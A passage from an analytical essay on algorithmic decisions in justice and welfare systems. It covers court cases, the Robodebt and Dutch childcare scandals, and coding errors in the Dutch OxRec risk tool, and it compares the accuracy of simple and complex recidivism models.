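The Supreme Court of Canada considered a different kind of complaint in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, objected to five tools the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, because researchers had developed and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Nobody had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not complain that the prison service had failed to explain its assessments.

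A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate as possible. In Ewert v. Canada (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers the results of assessment tools. It found that the service had broken the law because it had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might be culturally biased against Indigenous prisoners, but had kept using them without researching whether they were. Two judges disagreed on this point, reading the statute as a duty to keep accurate records. Their view resembles the Wisconsin Supreme Court's in State v. Loomis (2016) that a defendant has enough protection if he can check his answers to the assessment's questions.

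The ruling put the burden of testing the tools on the prison service, which had the data. Ewert could establish that the service had broken the law without proving that the tools misjudged Indigenous people. Proving that would have required data on many other prisoners, which even a complete explanation of his own scores would not have given him. He lost his constitutional claims because he had not proved that the tools were inaccurate for people like him. The court declared that the service had broken the law but did not order new assessments.

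This approach would have helped Loomis, because nobody had tested COMPAS in Wisconsin, but it would have done little for Rodríguez, whose problem was a wrong answer on the form.

### Risk scores in England and Wales

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have long used the Offender Assessment System, or OASys. *UK*, an investigation by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025. OASys scores inform decisions on bail, sentencing, the type of prison and access to rehabilitation courses.

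The basic calculation uses a person's sex, age at first sanction and at current conviction, number of previous sanctions and type of offence. It gives a percentage chance of proven reoffending within one year and within two. Other scores add staff ratings of matters such as housing, drug use, attitudes and temper control. Statewatch calls OASys artificial intelligence and *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a conventional statistical tool, but the label makes little difference to a prisoner who wants to know why his score went up.

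The Ministry of Justice has released a spreadsheet containing some of the formulas, so outsiders can see more of the calculation than Loomis could. Prisoners complain about the information entered about them. Several told Statewatch that their files listed the wrong offences, gave a co-defendant's details as theirs or labelled them gang members without evidence. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner, said people often do not know what staff have written about them, or get no real chance to respond before staff complete the assessment. He also said staff frequently ignore objections unless a lawyer presses them. One man who challenged an increase in his score said staff then accused him of behaviour resembling his original offence.

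These accounts come from too few people to show how common such errors are. A prisoner can dispute a wrong offence if he sees the entry, but to dispute a rating for "temper control", which is a staff member's opinion, he would also need the reasons for it. An official evaluation found that the scores predicted reoffending less accurately for Black, Asian and mixed-race offenders than for white ones. A prisoner could not discover this from his own file and, as in Ewert's case, only the authority could readily make the comparison.

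The government planned to replace OASys during 2026 with a system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, which will also use statistics on past reoffending. Police have begun to experiment with AI-written evidence. According to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, officers in Hertfordshire tried using language models to draft witness statements. This saved the officers time, but disclosure officers and prosecutors had to disclose every version. The defence could then compare the drafts and ask the witness about any changes.

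## Inquiries into systems that made mass errors

Official inquiries can obtain evidence that Eric Loomis never saw, such as internal emails, legal advice and the program itself, so they can establish when officials first knew that a system was wrong. That date matters because exposing an error achieves little if the people who can correct it already know about it.

Governments order inquiries after disasters, so the cases that inquiries examine are a biased sample. If a claimant calls about a confusing letter and the office fixes its formula within a month, nobody appoints a commission. Inquiries therefore can't show how often explanations prevent mass errors, and a commissioner's finding that a clearer letter would have helped is a judgement about something that never happened. An inquiry's record of who knew what, and when, is firmer evidence.

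### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt, one of Vredenburgh's examples, began in Australia in 2015. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while claiming benefits with tax office records of their pay. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total that each employer had paid over a year or part of one. If someone gave no fortnightly figures, the department spread the total evenly over the period.

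Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in thirteen fortnights and claims benefit in the other thirteen, when she earns nothing. Her employer reports the total for the whole year, so the department treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. These rates are invented and simpler than the real ones.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
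| --- | --- | --- |
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her real income | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | She made no claim | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The department concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 thirteen times and demands A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging works for someone whose wages never vary, but people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have steady wages.

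### What the letters asked people to prove

The first letters told people that their tax records differed from the income they had reported, and asked them to go online and confirm or correct the figure. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised these letters for not properly explaining that the department would average the total if people gave no more details. The letters also left out the phone number of the team that handled the reviews. The woman in the example could truthfully confirm that she earned A$26,000 that year and end up with a false debt because the department averaged that amount.

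To prevent this, she needed payslips or bank statements, in some cases from more than five years earlier. The department could have required employers to supply the records, and its staff had often done so before Robodebt. By law, the department had to establish that a debt existed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found in its July 2023 report that the scheme in effect made people disprove their debts.

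Deanna Amato learned of her alleged debt when the government took her tax refund. The department said she owed more than A$2,700. After she sued, it obtained the missing pay details itself and recalculated the debt as A$1.48.

A case-specific explanation would have exposed the error to almost anyone. The department need only have written, "We assumed you earned A$1,000 each fortnight from January to June, although you told us you earned nothing." The woman in the example would still have needed a department willing to believe her, or a tribunal able to compel it to accept her account.

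From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud. Before accusing them, it often sent a questionnaire to an online account they no longer checked, and it treated silence as evidence of guilt. Its notices didn't give the facts behind the accusation. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings the system had made without human involvement, it found that 93 percent were wrong.

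### Why exposure did not stop Robodebt

Newspapers and the #NotMyDebt campaign had explained income averaging to the public by January 2017, but the government kept using it to raise debts until November 2019.

Others had also found the legal flaw. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging did not fit the legislation. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed his rulings nor changed its method, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not cite them. In 2018 a law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft. The government conceded only after its own Solicitor-General agreed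 and Amato's case was about to reach judgment.

This record counts against the idea that a duty to explain the calculation would have ended Robodebt early. The officials who could have stopped the scheme either knew about the problem or should have known from the advice they had. The duty would probably still have protected many individuals, as Vredenburgh suggests.

A duty to give a justification might have done more. If every letter had needed to name the law that let the department treat an average as proof of a debt, somebody would have had to look for that law, and no such law existed. But the Royal Commission found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman when he investigated the scheme, so they might also have put a confident but false legal claim in every letter.

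Holmes called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Her report recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended publishing significant tribunal rulings on social security and ensuring that departments act on them. The events support the proposal on tribunal rulings more strongly, because people could understand division by 26 without an expert, and a ruling published in 2017 would have given every claimant's lawyer an argument that had already won.

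In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. In June 2021 a judge approved a class-action settlement that added A$112 million, including legal costs. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission then revealed how much officials had known, and the claimants sought more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

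### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and settles the amount later. From 2013 it used a model that had learned from earlier applications which features went with mistakes or fraud. The model gave each application a risk score, and staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

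Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who carried out these checks could not see why an application had scored high, so they had no particular fact to check and could not give the parent a reason. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text, and the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020 found that courts had also lacked relevant documents. Officials often recorded little or no reasoning when they accused parents of intent or gross negligence, a label that denied those parents an ordinary repayment plan.

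Yet a high score led only to a check. The repayment demands that followed ruined families. Suppose a mother received €8,000 to cover 80 percent of her €10,000 childcare costs, but could prove only €9,500 of her payments. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep 80 percent of €9,500, or €7,600, and repay €400. The tax authority demanded the whole €8,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years before abandoning it in October 2019, and later admitted that it had taken too long.

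Officials also targeted whole childminding agencies. In 2014 they stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used an agency they suspected of fraud. The National Ombudsman investigated 232 of these families' cases and reported in 2017 that the authority had stopped their money before establishing that they had done anything wrong. The authority had also asked for documents without telling parents clearly which ones were missing. It had picked out these families through their agency, so risk scores don't explain what happened to them.

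A public list of the model's inputs would have shown that it used nationality, which a lawyer could have challenged without knowing how much weight the model gave it. A letter naming the missing receipt would have let some parents supply it and keep their benefit. Neither would have helped the mother who could not prove the last €500, because the authority and the judges already understood the rule that cost her €8,000 and thought it lawful. As in Australia, the worst harm came from a harsh policy that officials defended after people had complained about it.

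More than 40,000 parents have since qualified as victims, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Some of their children had gone into care. The Dutch government's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a September progress letter to Parliament, describes continuing support for these young people. It lists the wrongful repayment demands first among the state interventions that hit their families.

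### A published formula with the wrong code

Nobody in charge seems to have known about the error in OxRec. Oxford University researchers developed this tool in 2016 from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners, and the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018. When the service advises a prosecutor or judge about someone, a probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about factors such as the person's age, earlier violence, income and drug use. The tool adds up the weights assigned to the answers and converts the total into a percentage chance of reoffending within one year and within two. For reoffending of any kind, a two-year chance below 30 percent counts as low risk and 50 percent or more as high.

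Anyone could read the formula and its weights in a scientific journal. SyRI's model was secret, and this one was about as open as a risk score gets. But according to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report that the Dutch justice inspectorate published in February 2026, the probation service had never once calculated the score correctly. The inspectors compared the published formula with the program code and found three faults that had been there since 2018:

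- The programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for everyone else. This made prisoners look less likely to reoffend and other people more likely.
- The program treated anyone imprisoned for less than six months as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, these people then got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one, so for them the two mistakes cancelled out.
- The weight for drug problems in the general reoffending score was 0.512 when it should have been 0.571, so drug users scored too low.

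The service had also left out two of the original questions. To avoid discriminating, it dropped the question on migration background and gave everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It had no data on severe mental illness, so the tool treated everyone as free of it, including people with psychosis. Developers can remove a question safely by recalculating all the other weights, but nobody did this.

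### How many people got the wrong score?

To estimate the damage, the inspectors generated all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers and calculated the score for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service did it.

| Risk category, compared with the intended one | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 78.8% | 94.2% |
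| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The tool's underestimates of general reoffending averaged 4.9 percentage points and its overestimates averaged 6.2, with some errors in each direction exceeding 15. A prisoner whose report gave a 47 percent chance of reoffending, for instance, might have had a 52 percent chance and belonged in the high category.

The inspectorate's press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), claimed on this basis that the service had misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter" of its recommendations. The simulation can't support that claim because it counts every possible person once, so an 80-year-old married woman with a high income and several violent convictions counts as much as a young burglar. Nobody has counted how many of the people the service actually advised on were put in the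 wrong category.

The true balance between scores that were too high and too low may also differ from the table. Three of the questionnaire's four answers for length of imprisonment describe terms of six months or more, so prisoners with such terms may be much more common among the 2.9 million combinations than among the suspects and offenders the service sees. If so, the simulation understates how often the tool rated people too high, because the swap raised the scores of those who were not in prison.

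The service used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. At that rate, OxRec would have produced about 300,000 scores between 2018 and the discovery of the errors in 2025, all calculated wrongly, though many were off by too little to matter.

### From the score to the sentence

A wrong score does harm only if someone acts on it. Probation officers made the final assessment themselves, and in 78 percent of cases it matched OxRec's category. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found several reasons to think the tool influenced them, although the match alone doesn't prove this, because they might have reached the same view without it. The software showed officers the score just before asking for their own conclusion, and required them to give reasons for departing from it. Training material described their judgement without OxRec as no more reliable than tossing a coin. It also suggested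 that officers who thought a risk was medium when OxRec rated it low should check whether the score was within a point or two of the boundary, but the average error was larger than that.

The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said that the score counted as much as their own estimate or decided doubtful cases, and some said they could depart from it. None could see the weights on screen, so an officer faced with a high score could not tell which answers had produced it.

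Two of the questions, one scoring the person's neighbourhood and the other recording income, were also disputed. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both as likely proxies for race or nationality. An authority may use them only under strict conditions, such as showing that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The law professor Gijs van Dijck had raised the neighbourhood problem in 2020, and Van Nispen put it to the minister, Dekker, that summer (Van Nispen and Dekker, 2020, in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, the official record of written parliamentary questions). Dekker replied that the score reflected social and economic status and did not select by ethnicity. His reply doesn't address the possibility that status and ethnicity are correlated.

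The probation service defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the result by only 0 to 2 percent on average. The inspectors noted that this makes the score harder to justify, because a question that barely affects the prediction can't improve it much. Nobody had tested how OxRec would perform without either question.

Van Dijck could criticise the neighbourhood score because the list of questions had been published, but the service changed nothing in the five years that followed.

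### The suspension and the minister's response

The inspectors told the service about their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Asked why this took so long, the state secretary for justice, Claudia van Bruggen, answered that so many staff relied on the tool that the service needed time to prepare new working methods (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). Until OxRec returns, officers make their assessments without it, with measures such as having a colleague check them.

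Van Bruggen's predecessor had responded to the report in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). He expressed regret and said the service would follow all the recommendations, verify the whole program before using it again and examine the two disputed questions. He attributed the wrong categories to faults in the software, but the simulation had also included the effect of the two missing questions, so the coding mistakes alone may account for less than 21 percent.

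He added that nobody could now establish whether the errors had changed any advice, let alone a sentence, because nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have thought without the score. When an MP asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly harsher sentence, Van Bruggen answered no in *Antwoorden Kamervragen* (2026) and referred to that letter. Her answer is accurate but not very reassuring, since the ministry had already said that such cases could not be identified. Jessica Westerik, the probation service's director, was more careful. She could not rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

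The service could at least correct the scores and tell people whose category was too high, though the ministry's letter did not propose this. If it has kept each person's 13 answers, it can run them through the repaired program. The people it tells, some of whom may still be serving sentences or living under supervision, could then ask a court to reconsider any decision that relied on the wrong category.

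The inspectors and the probation service also disagreed about whether OxRec counts as artificial intelligence under EU law. If it does, it would have to meet strict requirements from August 2030. The service said it does not, because the tool stops learning once it is in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, point out that most machine-learning systems stop learning too. They find the inspectors' view persuasive at first sight but leave the question open, since OxRec uses a statistical method from the 1970s in which people choose the variables and the computer only sets their weights. The swap was an ordinary programming mistake that could occur in any software, whether or not it counts as AI.

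### What an explanation of the score would have shown

The journal article described the formula that the service was supposed to use, but only the program, which was not public, showed the formula it actually used. The fault was already in place when the inspectorate's own study, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Op maat adviseren*, examined how the service prepares its advice, but inspectors found the swap only when they read the code.

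Defendants did get some explanation. The entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, states that the results went to the defendant, the prosecutor and the judge in an appendix to the advice. So a defendant knew the tool had been used, received a percentage, and could look up the formula. In principle, an expert could have entered the defendant's details into the formula and got a different number.

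Nobody is known to have done so, and it would have been harder than it sounds because the service defined 11 of the 13 questions differently from the original Swedish study. For example, the service counted volunteer work and caring for one's children as having a job, while the Swedish study required paid work. An expert who got a different result could easily have attributed it to the different definitions.

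A faithful explanation of each case would have removed that excuse by listing the 13 answers as the officer entered them, the weight the program gave each one, and the formula it applied. A man in prison would have read that the program had used the formula for people outside prison, and he would not have needed a statistician to question it. The explanation would also have shown the wrong drug weight, but only someone who compared it with the journal article would have noticed the error.

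Only an explanation with figures taken from the program itself would have exposed the swap. If staff had written the explanation from the published formula, it would have described the right calculation but attached it to the wrong result. A list of main reasons in words, such as "drug use and earlier convictions raised your score", would have been true but would not have revealed the error.

The swap made prisoners look safer than the tool's designers intended, and a prisoner who notices that his score is too low has good reason not to report it. Explaining decisions to the people affected is therefore more likely to expose errors that hurt them than errors that endanger others. The swap did both, so a suspect whose score was too high could have exposed it for everyone. If one report in a thousand had led a lawyer to check the figures, there would have been more than 40 checks a year, and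 it is hard to believe that all of them would have missed the swap for seven years. But this is a guess about how lawyers would have behaved, and what happened with the published formula gives some reason to doubt it.

The service could have found the fault more easily by testing its software. Before launch, it could have calculated scores by hand for a few invented people, some in prison and some not, and compared them with the program's results, which might have taken an afternoon. The inspectors found that the service had too few software tests to detect the mistake. It had also failed to carry out a required assessment of the privacy risks of its scoring tools.

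Such tests would not replace an explanation, because they cannot reveal a wrong answer on one person's form, like the one on Glenn Rodríguez's. Errors can also go unnoticed in simple models. OxRec was a sum of 13 weights that any statistician could follow, and the service still got it wrong for seven years.

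## Comparisons of simple and complex models on accuracy

Critics of a duty to explain worry that formulas as simple as OxRec's predict less well than complex models. They assume that the duty pushes authorities towards interpretable models, and that the best interpretable model makes more mistakes than the best opaque one. If both assumptions hold, courts that obey the duty will jail more harmless people and release more dangerous ones, and benefit offices will investigate more honest claimants.

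The first assumption depends on what the duty requires, since a city can show Ms Vega her entries whatever model it uses. Researchers can test the second by running both kinds of model on the same past cases. (Whether accuracy should come first is a moral question.)

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who reoffended higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers often prefer AUC because accuracy is misleading when an outcome is rare. If 0.7 percent of prisoners are later arrested for murder or manslaughter, a model that predicts no such arrests is 99.3 percent accurate but identifies none of those prisoners.

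### Tests on reoffending

The 0.7 percent figure comes from *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015). Zeng, Ustun and Rudin used the records of 33,796 prisoners from fifteen American states. They trained nine kinds of model on two thirds of the prisoners to predict arrest within three years of release, then tested them on the rest. One was a points score with at most eight inputs, each worth a whole number of points between −10 and 10. For arrests of any kind, it had an AUC of 0.72, against 0.73 for the best complex models. Its AUC was also within 0.02 of the best model's for drug offences and for general, domestic and sexual violence.

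For murder and manslaughter, the points score was much less accurate, at 0.62 against 0.70, though the test group contained only about 80 people arrested for those crimes. But a random forest, a standard complex method that averages many decision trees, scored 0.50, the same as guessing. Single decision trees, the older way to build a readable model, did little better than guessing on all three of the rarest crimes. A simple model's accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the method used to build it.

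A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used data on 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and set aside 1,000 as a test. They paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of 50 defendants each and predict who would be arrested again within two years. Individuals were right about 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS about 65 percent. A majority vote among the people who judged the same defendant was right 67 percent of the time, as was the formula. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reused the data, 47 percent of the 1,000 were arrested again, so predicting that no one would be arrested would have been right 53 percent of the time.

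With 1,000 defendants, chance alone can move an accuracy figure by about three percentage points either way, so the order of these results means little. They do show that COMPAS had no large accuracy advantage that might justify its secrecy. They are weaker evidence about whether complex models are more accurate, because COMPAS may not be complex. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a weighted sum, although Rudin thinks it is nonlinear.

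*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared simple and complex models more directly, using data on 1,954 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and 250,778 from Kentucky. The complex models included boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The interpretable models included the explainable boosting machine, which draws a curve for each input and adds up the values, so that a reader can see how much someone's age or arrest record contributed. In Broward County, neither kind of model was consistently better. In Kentucky, which had far more data, boosted trees scored higher than the best interpretable model on every type of crime, but never by more than 0.015.

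Wang and colleagues also built much shorter scores. One, for Kentucky, estimates the chance that a person will commit any new crime within two years. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and a third for at least five. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 mean chances of 12, 27, 50 and 73 percent. An authority could explain anyone's result in one sentence, but the score ranked people by risk clearly less well than the longer models did.

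Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, found a larger gap among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia. Boosted trees were 74 percent accurate, while the best interpretable model was 71 percent accurate, which would mean 300 more wrong predictions per 10,000 people. They tried only two interpretable methods, both old, and did not test the explainable boosting machine that did well in Kentucky. Some of the most useful inputs, such as the share of days a person had a job while on parole, are only known after release. A parole board deciding whether to release someone would not have them, so the gap could be different without those inputs.

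These are the AUCs for predicting crime of any kind:

| Place and period | Short points score | Longer interpretable model | Best opaque model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifteen states, three years | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Florida, two years | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Kentucky, two years | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Georgia, three years | not tested | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The researchers divided models between the last two columns differently. Florida's best "opaque" model was a weighted sum, which Wang and colleagues put in that class because such sums can have too many inputs to follow. Ingram and colleagues counted the same type of model, with up to 62 inputs, as interpretable. A defendant might find either model hard to understand.

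Moving a model to a new state reduced its accuracy more than simplifying it did. When Wang and colleagues trained complex models in Kentucky and tested them in Florida, the AUC for predicting any crime within two years fell by 0.035 to 0.06. In the other direction, it fell by 0.05 to 0.09. Interpretable models showed similar drops. Some of the drop may be because the Florida data counted all charges, while the Kentucky data counted only those that led to convictions. Even so, a court concerned about accuracy would do well to ask first whether anyone has tested the tool on local defendants. Nobody had done so in Eric Loomis's case.

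### Why a simple model is often among the best

Rudin and her co-authors attribute these near-ties to the large number of good models. Much of what determines whether someone reoffends is not recorded in their file, so many formulas are about equally accurate. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. If thousands of formulas perform about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is short.

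A simple model that is as accurate as a complex one may not exist, because all the good formulas might be long, for example if the useful signal is spread over hundreds of inputs. Zeng and colleagues say only that an equally accurate interpretable model may exist, and that finding one is computationally hard. Each of their points scores took hours to compute. Rudin, whose claim is mainly about tabular data with meaningful variables, reports that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model. But she chose the problems she worked on, and she is an author of both the fifteen-state study and the one on Florida and Kentucky.

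She adds that a readable model can lead to better predictions because it helps people notice problems in the data. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Her team gained more by reading the models, correcting the data and retraining. A benchmark that runs every method once on the same file does not measure this benefit.

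The most recent test is in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). It covers RisCanvi, a tool based on 43 facts about a prisoner, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with boosted trees. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases, training new models on the earlier ones and testing the models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Of those people, 29 percent returned within five years for a new crime. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model gets right, was 70.7 percent for boosted trees and 70.0 percent for a points score.

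Singh and Castillo then collected 78 points-based scores that had performed about equally well in training. Any two of them gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people on average, although two models that are each wrong about 30 people in 100 could disagree about as many as 60 if they were wrong about different people. But for roughly 30 percent of the prisoners, at least one of the 78 scores disagreed with the rest, so whether the prison rated them likely to reoffend could depend on which score it picked. Freiesleben and colleagues count this kind of disagreement among the better grounds for contesting a decision.

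The researchers propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 scores, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A prisoner would get the benefit of a successful challenge without finding the rival formula or hiring a statistician. The prison could still explain each score because it would come from a single points formula, though two prisoners' scores might come from different formulas.

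### What one point of accuracy is worth

Among 10,000 defendants, a gap of one point in accuracy means 100 more wrong predictions. The Catalan results show why that number settles little by itself. Applied to 10,000 releases with the same rate of reoffending, the error rates that Singh and Castillo report would produce these mistakes:

| Model | Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | Reoffenders missed | All mistakes |
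| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RisCanvi, as used now | 369 | 2,445 | 2,814 |
| Boosted trees | 3,309 | 351 | 3,660 |
| Points score | 3,053 | 493 | 3,546 |
| Lowest of 78 points scores | 1,974 | 902 | 2,876 |

The points score makes 114 fewer mistakes than the boosted trees and is about one percentage point more accurate. It wrongly flags 256 fewer people but misses 142 more who reoffend. So the boosted trees are the better choice only if missing a reoffender is more than 1.8 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Statistics can't determine how much worse it is, and a court deciding on detention might weigh the two errors differently from an office allocating places on a training course.

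RisCanvi makes the fewest mistakes of all because it rates hardly anyone as high-risk. It misses 84 percent of reoffenders, and a rule that predicted no reoffending would make only 86 more mistakes. RisCanvi is also a type of weighted sum, so its faults aren't evidence for complex models. The developers trained it on about a thousand cases, and the prisons lack the staff to update those data regularly.

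Catalan prison staff can lower a prisoner's score if they give reasons, but Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors then quoted the original high score to oppose parole. A more accurate score might help there, but so might a rule that stops prosecutors from citing a score that staff have lowered.

Benchmarks usually don't account for clerks' mistakes in entering data. Rudin points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If a clerk gets each entry wrong 1 percent of the time, 73 percent of the questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99 to the power of 130), compared with 19 percent for the 21 questions on Loomis's risk list and 3 percent for a score with three inputs. Many of these errors would have no effect, but a long questionnaire gives clerks more chances to make one that does.

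Explanations could recover some accuracy. If one person in fifty has a wrong entry that changes their result, and a case-specific explanation enables half of them to get it corrected, 100 results in every 10,000 would be put right. That would offset a one-point accuracy gap between a simple model and a complex one. Both rates are invented, but an authority would need to find out the real ones before claiming that explanation reduces accuracy.

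### The bail study

The best-known case for using a complex model comes from bail decisions in New York City. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained boosted trees on the records of more than half a million defendants. They estimated that if courts released people in the order the model suggested, crime could fall by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail. Alternatively, courts could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more crime. (By "crime" they mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.)

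The data don't include outcomes for jailed defendants, so for their main figures Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This could be wrong if judges noticed something in court that the records don't contain, such as a threat or a supportive family. If a judge jails the more dangerous of two people with identical records, the researchers can observe only how the safer one behaves after release.

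The researchers checked their results by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 14 fail to appear, while a strict judge releases 80 and 11 fail to appear. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they know, and let the model pick ten of them to jail. If six of those ten are among the 14 who failed to appear, eight failures remain among the 80 still released, compared with the strict judge's 11. This check doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it can only test the model's choice of whom else to jail, so it can't show whether the people the model would free are safe to release.

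The missing outcomes are less of a problem in the studies of released prisoners, because the researchers could follow everyone in them. Those samples still exclude people who were never released.

The bail study is strong evidence that judges rank defendants poorly, but its main figures compare the model with judges, not with a simple formula. Jongbin Jung and colleagues (2017) made that comparison on a different set of bail cases in *Simple rules for complex decisions*, and found that a short weighted checklist also did much better than judges, and about as well as random forests that used all the available information. *Man and machine* describes the evidence as mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. A city that wants the gains reported in the New York study might therefore get most of them from a checklist short enough to print on a card.

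### What short rules leave out

Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on the bail study, argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) that simple rules can reduce both accuracy and fairness because they treat people alike who differ in ways that matter. Under the three-line Kentucky score, for instance, a man of 60 whose five arrests were all in his twenties gets the same 73 percent as a man of 22 with five arrests last year.

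An invented example shows how this can hurt a disadvantaged group. A court can release 100 of 200 defendants. Half of the 200 have been arrested before, and 60 of those 100 come from a heavily policed district. Only 20 of the 100 with no earlier arrest come from that district. Of the people with no earlier arrest, 20 percent will reoffend. Among those who have been arrested before, 40 were arrested only once, long ago. Of these 40, 15 percent will reoffend, and 24 come from the district.

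| Rule | Whom the court releases | Reoffenders released | Released from the district |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any earlier arrest? | The 100 with none | 20 | 20 |
| Any earlier arrest, and how long ago? | The 40 with an old arrest and 60 of those with none | 18 | 36 |

The more detailed rule is both safer and more favorable to people from the district. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule in their model can be improved in both ways, assuming that people with the same relevant facts pose the same risk whatever group they belong to. They also prove that simplifying gives a decision-maker a reason to count group membership against people. Once the rule ignores how old an arrest is, for example, knowing that someone comes from the district may help the decision-maker guess the arrest's age.

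But the better rule in the example consists of two questions, and anyone can follow it. The proof implies that an authority can always gain by adding detail to a simple rule. It doesn't show that the best rule is too complex to explain, or how large the gain will be. It also assumes that the authority knows the true risk for every combination of facts. Real authorities estimate those risks from limited data, so a finer distinction may reflect only chance.

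The Catalan results on fairness are mixed. In the training data, the largest gap between groups in false alarm rates was 30 percentage points for the points score and 18 for the boosted trees, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's concerns might suggest. Among people released in 2019, the points score had the smaller gap, at 2.5 percentage points compared with 11 for the boosted trees. When Singh and Castillo searched for fair points scores and gave each prisoner the lowest of them, the gap fell to half a percentage point.

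### Poverty and fraud

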